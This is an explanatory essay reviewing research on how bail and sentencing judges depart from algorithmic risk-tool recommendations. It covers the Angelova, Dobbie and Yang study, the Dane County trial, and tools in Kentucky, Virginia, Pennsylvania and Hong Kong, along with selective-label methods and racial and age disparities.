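Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 119 (17%) later commit misconduct. An algorithm ranks the same 1,000 people by risk. If the court had instead released the 700 with the lowest scores, 102 (14.6%) would have committed misconduct, 17 fewer than under the judge.

The judge and the algorithm must release the same number of defendants because anyone can reduce misconduct by jailing more people. A judge who released only 300 might easily have a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm without being any better at recognising risk. When release rates are equal, a judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but prefers a stricter or more lenient cutoff will have exactly the same misconduct rate, so any difference must come from disagreement about who is riskier.

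Suppose the judge disagreed with the ranking about 200 people, releasing 100 whom the algorithm would have detained and detaining 100 whom it would have released. Comparing these choices with random swaps shows whether they involved any skill. If 30% of the 300 people the algorithm would detain would commit misconduct if released, releasing 100 of them at random would add about 30 failures. Detaining 100 people at random from the other group would prevent about 15. The total would be about 117, so this judge, with 119, did slightly worse than chance.

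A court could also ignore the algorithm and release 700 of the 1,000 people by lottery. The whole group contains 192 people who would commit misconduct (102 plus 90), and a lottery would release about 134 of them. The judge in the example easily beats this. Angelova and colleagues use the lottery as their benchmark when they write that a judge's overrides are "no better than random". The lottery is easier to beat than 100 random swaps because it uses none of the information in the scores, while the swaps keep most of it.

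Even if the judge's skill never changed, the number of failures among 700 released people would typically vary by about ten from one batch to the next by chance. Two extra failures are therefore no evidence against a judge, and even 17 might be partly bad luck.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

In the example, we assumed we knew how all 1,000 people would have behaved. In a real court, nobody would know this about the 100 defendants whom the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. Suppose 88 of the 600 people whom both would release committed misconduct. The algorithm's total would be 88 if none of those 100 defendants would have committed misconduct, and 188 if all of them would have. The judge's total of 119 lies between these figures, so we cannot tell from the records alone which did better.

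The judge may have jailed the missing 100 because of real warning signs that aren't in the data. If so, they were riskier than their scores suggest, and a researcher who assumes they would have behaved like released people with similar scores will make the algorithm look better than it is.

Angelova and colleagues get around this by comparing judges who see similar defendants. About 60 judges in the city cover the bail court in rotating day and night shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Among defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff, one judge may release 80%, another 90% and a third 98%. The third judge releases nearly everyone in this group, so the misconduct rate among those released is close to what it would be if everyone below the cutoff went free. The researchers draw a line through all the judges' results and extend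 it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cutoff. They repeat this for other cutoffs until they can compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

For all defendants together, the line reaches 14.7% at full release, with a standard error of one percentage point. Without this method, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm. Those limits come from assuming either that every jailed defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

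The method's weak point is that it extends the line beyond the judges' actual release rates. The researchers also tried a curved line and a cautious version that goes only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then considers the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. In the cautious version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

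The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores defendants much as the PSA does and recommends detention only for people with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges also receive a report with facts the tool does not use, such as homelessness, a description of the charges and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer has noted. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually takes less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attend. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

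Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40%. If the city had let the algorithm decide and kept release rates the same, it would have had about 300 fewer cases of misconduct a year.

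Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) have since published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*. They still report in the abstract that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, that 10% do better and that most overrides are no better than random. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 version.

Defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate. However, more defendants would commit misconduct. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have.

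These numbers also imply that the 170 people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released, so the judges as a group were jailing the safer defendants. One possible reason is that the study counts defendants as detained if they could not pay their bail, so some may have been jailed because they were poor rather than because they were dangerous. But the 9% depends heavily on the estimated rate for all defendants. If the true rate were one standard error higher, at 15.7%, the figure for those in jail would be about 15%, close to the rate among those released. So the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more secure than the finding that most do worse than a lottery.

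Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them, but the differences between judges are not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher relative to the algorithm, the rate in the later cases was 0.69 points higher on average. Most of the difference in performance between judges therefore seems to persist.

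### What the better judges do differently

To find out what separates good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a weaker group, who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group containing everyone else. The stronger group includes the 10% who beat the algorithm and also judges whose results were too uncertain to place in the weaker group. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

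The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar levels of risk, so a court could not tell them apart by their override rates. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, although that estimate is imprecise.

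The two groups also used the facts that the tool counts in similar ways. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions from those facts alone, then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always decided as their model did. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. But the stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The stronger judges therefore seem to have added useful private information to the recorded facts, while the weaker ones added mostly noise.

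The reports on defendants give some idea of what the noise was. Weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors or a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict it. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger group said they gave less weight to demographic facts such as race, and more to mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford to pay.

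The groups also set different release conditions. At the same risk score, weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. Stronger judges were 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision. This makes it harder to identify what the stronger judges were good at. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of their success came from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it. A court could adopt the same conditions without giving anyone more freedom to override the tool's risk estimates.

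The clearest example of a bad reason for departing is a reaction to someone else's case. Judges sometimes hear a case in which a defendant on pretrial release has been arrested for homicide, rape or a similar crime. A different judge usually released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points over the next four shifts. The drop came from the weaker group, whose rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger group's rate hardly changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the weaker group's rate about 12 points down by the second shift and back to normal by the fourth.

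Release rates after such a case fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The extra detentions were mostly of people whom the tool rated as low risk. Misconduct among those released barely changed, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real improvement. No judge would give a recent, unrelated murder as the reason on a departure form.

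### Aims the data do not record

Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks matter because the weaker judges may have been pursuing something other than a low misconduct rate, for example if they cared much more about violence than about missed court dates.

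Judges who were less accurate than the algorithm were not generally giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of judges did produce a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller gaps. The researchers also grouped defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

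These checks cannot rule out that a judge has aims that vary from case to case. For example, a judge might release parents of small children, who are found in every racial and age group. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so such a release would still go against it, but it would not be a failure of prediction. Where the law permits more purposes, the same figures would be much weaker evidence against the judges.

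### Two studies of New York judges

The best-known earlier study, Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used bail decisions in New York City. Manchanda and colleagues summarise it as showing that machine learning could predict missed court dates better than the judges did while reducing both detention and racial disparities. To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They then used the algorithm to select which of those people would have been jailed to match a stricter judge's release rate. The judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study does not test overrides.

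Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm was more complex than a points checklist. When Angelova and colleagues built a similar model for the city they studied, it reduced misconduct by an average of only 0.4 points more than the existing tool. Ninety-five per cent of judges did worse than this model. Most of the algorithms' advantage over judges apparently comes from applying simple facts consistently rather than from more sophisticated modelling.

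Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) uses a stricter test for calling a judge mistaken. It counts a New York judge as making systematic errors only if no plausible combination of private information and preferences, within certain limits, could explain the judge's decisions. At least 20% of judges failed this test. Although the cities differ, this figure is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' 90%, because it is a minimum and because a judge can do worse than an algorithm on average without making any single kind of mistake that outsiders can prove.

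### The randomised trial in Dane County

None of these studies shows whether giving a judge a score improves the judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a direct test in Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. A court employee numbered cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

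In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They treated the decision as a choice between cash bail and a "signature bond" (release without a deposit). An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives counts that allow a comparison of the two groups.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
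|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required no cash although the tool recommended it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash although the tool did not recommend it | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge required cash | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases where they did not see it, so the recommendation cannot explain most of the agreement in cases where they did. Seeing it raised agreement by about six percentage points but did not change how often judges required cash bail, so any effect was on which defendants had to pay.

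To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers again had to deal with selective labels, and randomisation helped. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and 600 people in the first group go free without a deposit and behave well, compared with 610 in the second. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people, *N*, who would behave well if released. The judge required cash unnecessarily from *N* − 600 people in the first group and *N* − 610 in the second. The second group therefore had about ten fewer unnecessary requirements, even though nobody knows *N*. The same reasoning works for people who were released and committed misconduct, whom the court can count directly.

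Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not significantly change the overall error rate, the number of unnecessary cash requirements or the number of released people who then missed court or offended. They also looked for the best rule for when to show judges the score. The best one they found was to provide it only for defendants with several high risk scores, which would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

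The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the researchers could work out limits on how well it would have performed. In most disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it. The defendant's later behavior showed whether cash had been necessary, and often it had not. The tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judges did, without significantly reducing the number of people who misbehaved after release.

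Whether this makes the tool worse depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash requirement is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that goes wrong. For new violent crime, they favour the judge even if the unnecessary requirement is only about a third as bad. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any weighting that the researchers tried.

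The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were harsher than the judges' too. This is weak evidence about current models, and Llama 3 received no private information that it could have used.

The trial's finding is tentative. The 1,891 cases are interim data from about 40% of those enrolled, and with fewer than 950 in each group, the trial could easily miss an improvement of two or three points. Judges who see scores for half their cases may also begin to take the same approach as the tool in the other half, which would hide part of the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could interact with a trial's design and alter its results.

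### Kentucky's default and who benefited from it

In 2011 Kentucky required courts to use a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants who were released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none.

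Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk rating. Some of this difference could reflect case details missing from the data. If it doesn't, judges' discretion brought back a disparity that strictly following the default would have prevented, at least among people with the same rating. An overall override rate would not reveal this difference because it doesn't separate defendants by race.

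Recommendations can still matter in close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations for some cases but not for others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly.

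### Judges who cite the score when it helps

Interviews with judges support this explanation. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American cities, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Most judges doubted the scores, citing them when convenient and otherwise setting them aside.

One judge admitted to using a low score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Another found the score most useful on days with no time to read the file. A third dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack cocaine because the score came from a long, old criminal record. Esthappan later saw the same judge detain a man with a low score because the man had used a high-capacity gun magazine, which the tool did not count.

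The last two overrides might have been good ones. Judges can consider the kind of weapon, which the tool doesn't take into account, and an old record may deserve less weight than the tool gives it. But the interviews cannot show whether the overrides were good, because Esthappan had no data on outcomes and relied mainly on what judges said about themselves.

The interviews are more informative about incentives. Several judges feared newspaper coverage of a release that went wrong, and some had to stand for re-election. A judge who releases someone against a high score takes a political risk, but one who jails someone against a low score takes almost none, because nobody finds out that the person would have behaved well. Selective labels therefore distort judges' incentives as well as researchers' data. Court data also do not record judges' aim of avoiding blame, which could explain some harsh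 overrides that look like prediction errors.

The interviews also show a weakness in written reasons. If judges mention the score when it supports them and give reasons for discounting it when it doesn't, an auditor who reads their written reasons will overestimate how much the score influenced decisions.

### Why the results differ

An algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judges beat the tool in Dane County. The results probably differ mainly because of where the tools' cutoffs were set. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County had set them. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%. A tool that much stricter than the judges will often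 recommend cash bail unnecessarily, even if it ranks people well. With a more lenient cutoff, the same scores might have matched or beaten the judges. The trial shows that the county's recommendations were too harsh to follow automatically, but it does not show that the judges were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The judges in the two places may also have had different amounts of information that the tool lacked. In the mid-Atlantic city, they mostly decided from a short report before the hearing began. A judge who hears from lawyers on both sides has more chances to learn such information. Hearing from them should make overrides more accurate, though it also gives the judge more irrelevant details to react to.

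The Dane County trial could also show no benefit even if the tool ranked defendants very well, because seeing its recommendations changed so few of the judges' decisions. Agreement with the recommendations rose by about six points. If three-quarters of those changes were improvements and a quarter were mistakes, the error rate would fall by only about three points, which a trial of this size would probably miss. Kentucky had the same problem statewide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even an accurate tool can't improve decisions much if judges reject its advice in half the cases where it disagrees with them, or follow it mainly when they already agree.

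An average can hide differences between judges. If the mid-Atlantic researchers had reported only the 2.4 points of extra misconduct, a court might reasonably have abolished overrides for everyone, including the judges who were improving on the algorithm. The Dane County results are also averages, and could have arisen if the score improved some judges' decisions and worsened others'. Courts may not be able to identify the better judges reliably enough to give them more leeway, because the estimates for individual judges are so imprecise.

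## Departures in sentencing, where there is no agreed right answer

In the study comparing bail judges with an algorithm, an override could count as a mistake because the law in that city gave judges one aim, preventing misconduct before the case ended. Sentencing judges also weigh what the offender deserves, deterrence and mercy, so a departure can be right even if it leads to more reoffending.

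### Why the bail test does not carry over

Suppose a judge has two people to sentence and room in prison for one. A 20-year-old who stole a bicycle has a 40% risk of reoffending, and a 50-year-old who emptied several pensioners' savings accounts has a 15% risk. A judge who cared only about risk would imprison the thief. Many people would think it fairer to imprison the fraudster, even though that raises the expected number of reoffenders from 0.15 to 0.40 and would be an error by the method used in the bail studies.

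A sentence can also do well on that test and be unjust. Ten years in prison would keep the 20-year-old from stealing bicycles for a long time, but the punishment would be out of proportion to the crime.

Researchers can see the sentence and any later crime, but not what else the judge was trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem.

Sentences also differ in length, whereas the bail studies treat release as a yes/no choice and compare a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate. Two judges can impose the same total number of months but distribute them very differently among defendants. Researchers can still find out whether a tool achieved what the legislature wanted, how much extra crime the departures allowed, and whether judges applied their reasons evenly.

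### Virginia's plan to divert low-risk offenders

When Virginia abolished parole in 1994, it wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission developed a risk assessment to select them, and courts began using it statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the guidelines form recommended "alternative punishment". This usually meant probation, but it could also mean a short jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison.

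Judges diverted only 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Refusing was easy because a judge who ignored the recommendation and imposed an ordinary guidelines sentence still counted as following the guidelines and did not have to give a reason. Virginia's concurrence rate, which stayed at about 80% in these years, therefore did not reflect how often judges rejected the tool's recommendations.

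Some of these refusals resulted from bargains between lawyers. About 88% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, many with an agreed sentence, and prosecutors could see the risk score while they negotiated. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible for a risk assessment never had one. The commission's staff told the researchers that assessments were missing more often when the lawyers had already agreed on a sentence.

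Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it to find out whether the recommendation changed sentences. The two groups were alike in age, record and offence, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff almost certainly came from the recommendation. Defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The later *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published study reports a gap of about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

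This comparison shows only what happened near the cutoff. To measure the tool's overall effect, the researchers compared eligible defendants in the two years before July 2002 with those in the two years after. They then subtracted the change among defendants who were not eligible, such as people convicted of assault. The subtraction removes anything that affected all sentences in those years, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The appendix gives these estimates:

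| Outcome | Change due to the tool | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 1.0 points higher | 0.8 |
| Length of sentence | about 4% longer | 2.3 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | 0.8 points higher | 0.5 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | 1.6 points higher | 0.6 |

The tool therefore did not reduce incarceration, which was its purpose, and there is no sign that it reduced crime. The first three changes could easily be chance. The fourth is harder to dismiss as chance, but it is one of many measures the researchers tried, and most of the others show no clear change. In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported a small but statistically significant rise in reoffending. In the version published in 2024, they concluded only that there were no detectable gains in public safety.

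### Why incarceration and reoffending did not fall

Incarceration didn't fall, because judges also responded when the tool did not recommend diversion. They diverted only 16% of those defendants. In the 2019 version, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had designed the tool only to make sentences milder, but judges seem to have taken a missing recommendation as advice against diversion. A designer who flags one group for leniency should expect decision-makers to treat people without a flag more harshly.

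Moving prison time from safer to riskier people should reduce crime, at least while the riskier people are locked up. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether prison instead made people more likely to offend and found no evidence of it. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were more often imprisoned, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

The possible gain was small, however, because the tool's AUC was only 0.58. Among offenders who stayed out of prison, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest tenth. If, for every 100 offenders, judges had imprisoned five more from the riskiest tenth and five fewer from the safest, and prison had prevented every new crime, the reconviction rate would have fallen by 0.7 percentage points. The published estimate for reconviction is consistent with a fall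 of at most about 0.3 points.

Judges also used the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and afterwards was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of recommended defendants in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. One Virginia judge, asked about risk assessment, said "I also don't go to psychics". Use may have declined because judges tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or because the effect of the initial training wore off.

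The appendix simulates, in four ways, what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Sentences become shorter in all four, but the effect on the incarceration rate varies. If every low-risk defendant had stayed out of jail and prison, the rate would have been 19 percentage points lower. If the low-risk defendants facing prison had instead received a year in jail, it would have been 7 points lower. In one simulation the rate rises by 5 points, probably because every higher-risk defendant receives the average sentence for similar people, which is never zero.

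According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the published study also estimates that reoffending would have been slightly higher if judges had followed the tool. This estimate is tentative because of selective labels. The researchers assumed that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't settle whether judges should have followed the tool, because the legislature wanted fewer nonviolent offenders in prison and might have accepted slightly more crime to achieve that.

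Virginia's tool for sex offenders, which can only raise the top of a sentencing range, also had the opposite of its expected effect. The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study found that after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 24% shorter. The researchers' best explanation, which several judges suggested to them, is that a low score protected lenient judges from public anger. The study could not test this directly, but it fits the finding from bail that recommendations change how much blame a judge expects.

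### Black and white defendants with the same score

The tool did not use race, but Black defendants generally received higher scores. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier imprisonment contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status. Virginia later removed employment and marital status from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterwards.

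Higher risk scores for one group do not necessarily lead to harsher sentences for that group. A UMass Chan Medical School brief on race and risk assessment says that a tool has a disparate impact if people of colour get higher scores on average and receive harsher penalties as a result. In Virginia as a whole, there is evidence of higher scores but not of harsher penalties resulting from them. The published estimate is that the tool lengthened Black defendants' sentences by about 4% relative to white defendants', with a standard error of about 5%, so the effect could be zero or an increase of more than 10%. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool was introduced, which may be why it changed so little.

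The result was worse in the half of courts where the recommendation seemed to influence judges most. There, the 2019 version found that Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. Those courts may differ from others in ways unrelated to the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac treat the finding as a warning rather than a general result.

Judges' departures contributed to the disparity. In the published study's appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between judges and for a second risk score of their own. Facts missing from the data might explain some of it. But people can object to this pattern without knowing the correct sentence, because race is not a lawful reason for a longer sentence.

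Strict compliance might not have removed the disparity. If all low-risk defendants had avoided incarceration, Black defendants' sentences would have become about 18% longer relative to white defendants', because fewer Black defendants had low scores. If the low-risk defendants facing prison had received a year in jail instead, the change would have been about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gap in scores has a larger effect when the sentences for low and high scores differ more, so a commission can reduce that effect without changing the tool by making the recommended sentences more similar.

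### Young defendants: higher risk and less blame

Being under 30 added 13 points to a Virginia defendant's risk score, while five or more past imprisonments added only nine. Young people reoffend more often, so the points made sense for predicting risk. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, since young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced.

Stevenson and Doleac measured how the tool affected this practice. After Virginia adopted it, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer. If judges had followed the tool completely, the increase in incarceration would have been 15 points, so judges prevented nearly three-quarters of it. In the published version's alternative simulations, full compliance raises the rate by 8 to 16 points, and the actual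 increase is between 4 and 5 points in most of the checks.

The appendix also reports that young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence. One reason may be that a 20-year-old can get a high score largely because of age, while a 45-year-old needs a long criminal record to get one. Judges may think that only the record deserves punishment.

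Judges' leniency might have corrected the tool, reflected a conflict between two legitimate aims, or come from unexamined habit. The system's designers would need to respond differently in each case.

Judges may have been lenient because they knew that particular young defendants were safer than their scores suggested. If so, a better predictor should explain part of the leniency. Stevenson and Doleac built one from a wider set of records, but adding it to the comparison barely changed the effect of youth. The predictor could not capture information that judges had but the records lacked, such as a teenager's break with a violent older friend, so some departures may still have corrected errors in the scores. If most did, the commission should improve the tool. It could start by splitting the age band for everyone under 30, which gives an 18-year-old and a 29-year-old the same points. Judges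 could then depart for specific facts about a young person but not for youth itself.

A judge may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the defendant deserves less punishment. Stevenson and Doleac favour this explanation for leniency toward young defendants because the law often treats young adults as less to blame. A more accurate tool would not resolve this conflict of aims, and could worsen it by giving youth even more weight as a risk factor. The legislature or the commission would have to decide how much extra risk to accept to be lenient toward the young. It could, for example, recommend diversion for the lowest-risk quarter of defendants under 23 and the lowest-risk quarter of older ones. Some older defendants would then miss out despite having lower scores than younger defendants recommended for diversion. The commission could estimate how much extra reoffending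 the rule would cause before adopting it.

Judges also need to know that age is in the score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) summarises an argument by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who call youth a "double-edged sword". A judge who doesn't know how the score works may take a 19-year-old's high score as a sign of an unusually bad record and impose a longer sentence, even though the judge believes that youth calls for a shorter one. Prison Policy Initiative recommends training and transparency. In Virginia, a line on the front page showing how many points were added for age would give judges much of the information they need.

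Some judges may go easier on young people out of habit, without considering whether the particular defendant is immature, or may see immaturity more readily in some defendants than in others. The remedy would be to ask for evidence of immaturity and then check whether judges apply this ground for leniency evenly across racial groups, offences and courthouses. Leniency that passed that check would have a much stronger claim to be a considered judgement about blame.

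*Sentencing with or without guidelines* (Cheng and Chan, 2026) provides evidence that writing the ground down may help. It compares sentences for burglary, assault and drug trafficking in England and Wales, where guidelines list youth or immaturity as a mitigating factor, with sentences in Hong Kong, which has no such list. English judges took the factor into account in 6% of burglary cases and 7% of assault cases, and it was associated with lighter sentences for both offences. In Hong Kong, youth was not among the factors judges considered in burglary cases. In assault cases it affected whether the offender went to prison but not for how long, and in drug trafficking cases it was associated with shorter sentences.

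Cheng and Chan conclude that guidelines can protect attention to the individual better than unrestricted discretion. Their comparison of England and Hong Kong gives this only moderate support. The English data come from a survey judges filled in for each case in 2014, while the Hong Kong data come from judges' written reasons between 2017 and 2020. A survey form may lead judges to record more factors without considering more. The Hong Kong data also cover fewer cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

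A conflict of aims best fits the overall pattern in Virginia, because the leniency was large, had a basis in law, and did not depend on the predictor. But an average over thousands of cases cannot show that each departure was justified, and Virginia did not collect reasons from judges who sent low-risk defendants to jail.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the same reluctance to jail young defendants may have led earlier bail studies to overstate judges' prediction errors. That reluctance probably explains little of the judges' errors in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm within every age group.

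### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Judges in Virginia used their risk tool selectively, while judges in Pennsylvania mostly did not look at theirs. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment for sentencing in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020, after years of public opposition. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, gender and previous convictions to give a score from 0 to 18. To satisfy critics, the sentencing commission stopped showing judges the score. The guidelines form instead shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, as a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing, and "NA" if the risk is in between.

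For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Several didn't know where on the form to find it. One didn't believe their county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. But judges interested in risk assessment were probably more likely to agree to an interview, so the sample probably doesn't understate use of the tool. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

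Pruss found that the judges ignored this tool because it advised them on whether to order a report, and they did not want to change how they decided that. Some ordered a report in every case that went to trial, and others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. These findings match neither the fear of some critics that judges will follow such tools blindly nor the expectation of others that judges will resist them out of distrust. Most of the judges wanted more data, and some strongly supported risk assessment at other stages of a case.

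A concurrence rate would be misleading here. A judge who orders a report for everybody would match every recommendation to order one without reading the form, while a judge who never orders one would appear to override each of those recommendations.

Ignoring the recommendation was sometimes the better choice. The recommended report could take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might wait in jail for longer than the sentence itself would have lasted. One judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". This objection requires no private information about the defendant. The commission could have found the problem by asking judges and probation officers how the recommendation would work in practice, and some probation officers had warned publicly that the tool would overload them.

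Judges told Pruss they would have preferred other information, including how the tool arrived at its result and how different sentences affect reoffending. A risk score does not show the effect of different sentences. It may put a person's chance of reoffending at 40%, but a judge choosing between prison and drug treatment needs to know how each would change that figure.

### Differences between judges in Hong Kong

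Researchers can measure how much judges disagree even when nobody knows which of them is right. In *Judicial Disparity, Deviation, and Departures from Sentencing Guidelines*, Cheng, Ri and Pushkarna (2020) did more than count departures in Hong Kong drug trafficking cases. The guidelines there match each band of drug weights to a range of sentences.

The *arithmetic starting point* depends on where the drug weight falls within its band. At the time, trafficking up to 10 grams of cocaine or heroin carried a range of 24 to 60 months. Five grams is halfway through the band, so the arithmetic starting point is 42 months, halfway through the range. For 9 grams it is 24 + 0.9 × 36, or about 56 months. The *percentage deviation* is the judge's starting point minus the arithmetic one, divided by the arithmetic one. For 5 grams, a judge who starts at 54 months deviates by +29% and one who starts at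 30 months by −29%. Neither judge has departed from the guidelines, although one starting point is almost twice the other.

In 356 drug cases, judges rarely sentenced outside the ranges, but Cheng and colleagues attributed about 8% to 10% of the variation in deviations to differences between judges. That figure is a share of the variation, not the size of the gap between judges' sentences. Most of the variation arose between cases before the same judge, some of it for good reasons. Deviations are measured from an arithmetic starting point that depends only on the type and weight of the drug, so both an arbitrary reduction and a reduction for a courier threatened by a gang count as deviations.

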